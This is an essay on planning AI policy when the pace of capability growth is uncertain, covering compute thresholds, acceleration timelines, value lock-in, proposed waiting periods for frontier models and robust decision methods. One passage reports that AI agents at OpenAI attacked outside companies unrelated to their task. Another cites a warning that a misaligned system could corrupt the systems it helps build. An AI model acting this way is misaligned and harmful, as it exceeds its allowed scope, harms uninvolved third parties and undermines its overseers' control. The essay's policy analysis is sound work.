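Legislators often use computing power as a substitute for a model's ability because it is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. As software improves, models of the same ability need fewer calculations and can fall below a fixed threshold. If better methods cut the calculations needed by 60% a year, a model of the same ability would need only about 6% as many after three years.

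Capability triggers are also hard to apply. METR's tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so nobody could now tell when AI had reached any of the levels in the table. A government that wants to use such a trigger has to pay for longer tests first.

### Acceleration: begin before the need is obvious

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. They expect a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorships, claims to resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. If a century's events took place in a decade, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

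MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that better AI could help people decide faster on some problems, which planners can leave until that help arrives. Other problems arise before then, or need preparation that only people and institutions can do beforehand. For instance, a constitution that prevents a small group from using AI to seize power has to be in force before the group has the means to do so.

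The model by Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of how early to start a response. Suppose AI does all the research, each improvement doubles capability, and each doubling takes on average 76% as long as the last. Li and colleagues calculate a 95% chance that at least 2.15 times the current average doubling time remains before capability in the model becomes infinite. To have that chance of finishing in time, a 12-month response would need to start while doublings still take at least about 5.6 months on average (12/2.15).

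Their example starts with doublings of 4.5 months, which is already too late for a twelve-month response with that degree of confidence. The average time left is longer, at 4.2 times the current doubling time. A planner who relied on it would wait until doublings took 2.8 months, and would then be late slightly more often than not. If progress came in 1% steps, the date would be more predictable, and the planner could wait until doublings took about 3.5 months.

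These figures are only illustrative. In one respect they overstate the time planners have, because they measure the time until capability becomes infinite, and it would reach a dangerous level sooner.

Planners would get more warning if they could measure the feedback loop directly. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers. These reports would help show whether acceleration could continue or was giving way to fast exponential growth. Companies already know how long their training runs take, so reporting would take little extra work, although they would need a common definition of a generation.

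Ord also lists stronger measures, including limits on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory pauses at certain levels and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. He warns that fast self-improvement leaves less time to prepare, and that bigger jumps between models give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable ones. He adds that a single misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, could corrupt every system it helps to build.

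If acceleration never comes, a government that acted early will have spent money on the wrong problems and may be stuck with rules written for AI that does not exist. That risk is a good reason to begin with cheap, easily reversed steps, such as reporting requirements, emergency exercises and draft legislation, but a much weaker reason to do nothing.

### Levelling off: build resilience and avoid long commitments

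Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They do not predict that AI systems will stop improving. They argue that companies and institutions adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working.

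Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. For example, a hospital that can keep working without its computers is safer from both AI-assisted and ordinary attacks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. That policy might make sense if superintelligence were close, but they argue that it would make an ordinary technology more dangerous.

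Slow growth is also a reason to avoid large investments that take decades to pay off. Suppose an electricity company expects demand from data centres to double every two years and builds enough capacity for the next five years, or 5.7 times today's demand. If demand levels off at twice today's, 65% of that capacity will be idle. If the company builds only two years ahead at a time, at most half will be idle. It will probably pay more per power station, but it can stop building if demand levels off.

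Investors and grid operators were already facing this problem in 2026. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The International Energy Agency found that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeded what local grids could support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Neither fact shows that AI capability is near a limit, because share prices can fall when investors have paid too much, and a power shortage can delay data centres that customers still want.

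Planning for a plateau works badly if progress continues. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, a regulator that took two years to approve each system would be approving systems when the newest ones had time horizons 64 times as long. Resilience is useful whichever path progress takes, but slow adoption and slow rule-making depend much more on the plateau forecast being right.

### A stable regime may be hard to leave

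If technological change settles down, the political arrangements in place at the time could last much longer than any before. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values almost perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more.

Past regimes changed partly because rulers died, successors disagreed and officials rebelled. Institutions run by AI might avoid all three. Digital systems don't age, and their operators can store exact copies in many places, detect errors and restore a system whose aims have drifted. The remaining dangers would come mostly from outside, and a government that dominated the world, or a binding agreement among the strongest powers, could remove most of them. A technological plateau would also help such a regime last, because rivals could not invent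 weapons or forms of organisation that the regime had not prepared for.

A small annual risk of collapse adds up over long periods. An institution with a 1% chance of collapsing each year lasts 100 years on average and has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. To last a million years on average, it would have to reduce the annual risk to one in a million. No human institution has come close to that, so the argument depends on AI being far more reliable than people.

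Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such lock-in would be feasible. It would also require AI that reliably pursues the aims it was given, and someone powerful enough to impose those aims. But the harm could be permanent, so planners should take particular care over the terms of any arrangement that might outlast them. They can give emergency powers an expiry date, divide control of the most capable AI systems among several institutions, and avoid permanently granting resources that nobody uses yet. These precautions matter most when a stable period follows rapid acceleration, because whoever is ahead when growth slows may stay ahead.

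### Can governments choose the curve?

So far, planners have had to adapt to the pace of technological change. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help make that pace a matter of choice by backing international work on the technical methods and rules that a deliberate slowdown would need. They do not call for a slowdown now. They argue that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet. The full letter appears in thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

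Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but in an early count only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed it. The signers included many senior researchers.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower AI development. Amodei had thought this made little sense in 2023, when AI was too weak for researchers to learn much about its dangers by studying it. Two things had changed by 2026. AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside companies that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI safer.

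That month, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to coordinate, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it.
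- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- Models that reached certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

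The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on the same day OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The two proposals correspond to the two meanings of a stable regime. Amodei's waiting period would limit the growth rate, while Altman and Brockman's limits would cap the level of capability.

### What a delay buys

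Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its own next model by at least six weeks, and it will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses the AI Futures Project's model and gets a much smaller figure. He estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The delay is shorter than the postponement because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

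A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every generation. It works as a legal minimum generation time. The table shows what a 75-day wait would do if a company could make no progress on the next generation while it waited.

| Time per generation without the rule | With the rule | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 165 days | 1.8 times |
| 30 days | 105 days | 3.5 times |
| 10 days | 85 days | 8.5 times |

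The rule restrains progress most when generations become very short, and Ord's theorem implies that a minimum generation time would rule out a singularity. This makes the rule attractive to a planner who doesn't know whether progress will accelerate.

Companies could keep working with their older models during the wait. They might also try to release many small improvements, none large enough to trigger the rule. Lifland assumes that the rule applies to every improvement, which favors the rule, and still finds only modest delays.

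| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. They leave out the power to block dangerous models, which could cause a much longer delay. The waiting period alone would still provide far less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

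Several critics want AI development slowed much more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he had compared the September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, but decided after the November essay that 85 was more accurate than 50. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. His group's plan includes a joint pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan's hopes for world leaders to a fairy tale. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects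 a pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

### Regulatory capture and foreign competition

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but small developers cannot. If an assessment cost $5 million, for instance, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one.

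Legislators can avoid most of the problem Sacks describes by exempting everyone far from the frontier. But small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and alter, and extending the rules to them would bring the problem back. The objection is therefore much stronger against uniform rules than against a waiting period that binds only a few of the richest companies.

Enforcement may be harder than exemptions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on the plan, thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a determined company could not game. The post says companies have not given outside evaluators the same full access as employees, because they also have trade secrets to protect.

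Foreign competition limits how long one side can slow down. If a leader works at a fraction s of its rival's speed, a lead of M months lasts M/(1 − s) months. With a six-month lead, the leader can work at half speed for a year. With a three-month lead, typical of the gaps Amodei describes between American companies, it can work at that speed for only six months. This is why companies want a law that binds their domestic rivals, and why Lifland thinks a slowdown lasting years needs an agreement with China.

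The first responses from governments were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports to lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer slowdown at home, but the controls may also make China less willing to join one. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen note that no new laws had followed by early December.

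Tools for pacing are therefore worth preparing, but planners can't rely on pacing yet. A government that has built the tools can use them if growth accelerates and leave them unused if it doesn't.

### Planning without knowing the curve

Engineers and water managers often plan for futures without knowing how likely each one is. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a method for this, now known as robust decision making. Analysts start with a few candidate plans and use a computer to test each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them.

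In AI policy, this would mean testing a plan against different doubling times, ceilings and delays instead of one forecast. If a plan failed only when doubling times fell below three months, planners would know what to monitor and where to add protection.

Adaptive pathways add a timetable that depends on events. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) maps out which actions can follow one another and the conditions under which each becomes inadequate. Planners start with actions that keep later options open, choose signs to monitor, and switch early enough for the next action to be ready. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences follows this approach. As updated in 2023, it calls for a decision by 2040 on how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier, so that the new defences can be working by 2070. The authorities monitor sea level and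 other indicators and can bring these dates forward.

Planners usually have decades of warning about sea-level rise but may have only months for AI. An adaptive plan for AI therefore needs shorter lead times, which planners can get by doing the slowest work in advance.

### When a hedge wins

An invented example shows when this is worth the money. A government needs a safety programme in place before AI reaches a dangerous level. The programme costs $30 billion and takes 24 months, and each month it is late causes $10 billion of damage. The government will recognise a warning level that is an eighth of the dangerous level and at least a year away.

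If growth is exponential with six-month doublings, AI goes from the warning level to the dangerous level in 18 months. If each doubling takes 24% less time than the last, the same rise takes 14 months. If growth levels off, AI never reaches the warning level.

The government can choose among three policies:

- **Wait:** start the whole programme at the warning level.
- **Prepare now:** complete the whole programme immediately.
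- **Hedge:** spend $10 billion now on the slowest parts, such as training staff and passing laws. The rest then takes 12 months after the warning and costs $25 billion, because splitting the work adds $5 billion.

The table gives each policy's total cost in billions of dollars. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much more the policy costs than the best policy for that curve.

| Policy | Levels off | Exponential | Accelerates | Largest regret |
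|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 90 (60) | 130 (100) | 100 |
| Prepare now | 30 (30) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 30 |
| Hedge | 10 (10) | 35 (5) | 35 (5) | 10 |

The hedge has by far the smallest worst-case regret, although it is not the cheapest policy on any of the curves. It costs little if growth levels off and finishes on time if growth accelerates.

The hedge loses that advantage if the second part of the work takes more than 16.5 months, the point at which the two policies have the same largest regret. At 18 months instead of 12, the hedge would be four months late under acceleration and cost $75 billion, a regret of $45 billion, so preparing now would be the safer choice. With the original 12 months, the hedge also loses its advantage if the government notices the warning level more than 4.5 months late. That limit would fall to 2.5 months if each month of lateness caused $50 billion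 of damage, and if the damage were irreversible, the government would have to allow for no lateness at all.

Regret doesn't depend on how likely each curve is, so a planner with firm views about the odds may choose differently. Preparing now has the lowest average cost if the chance of levelling off is below 20%. Waiting has the lowest average cost only if that chance is above 85%, or above 90% if the alternative is acceleration. A planner who puts the chance between 20% and 85% should hedge, however the remaining probability is split between exponential growth and acceleration.
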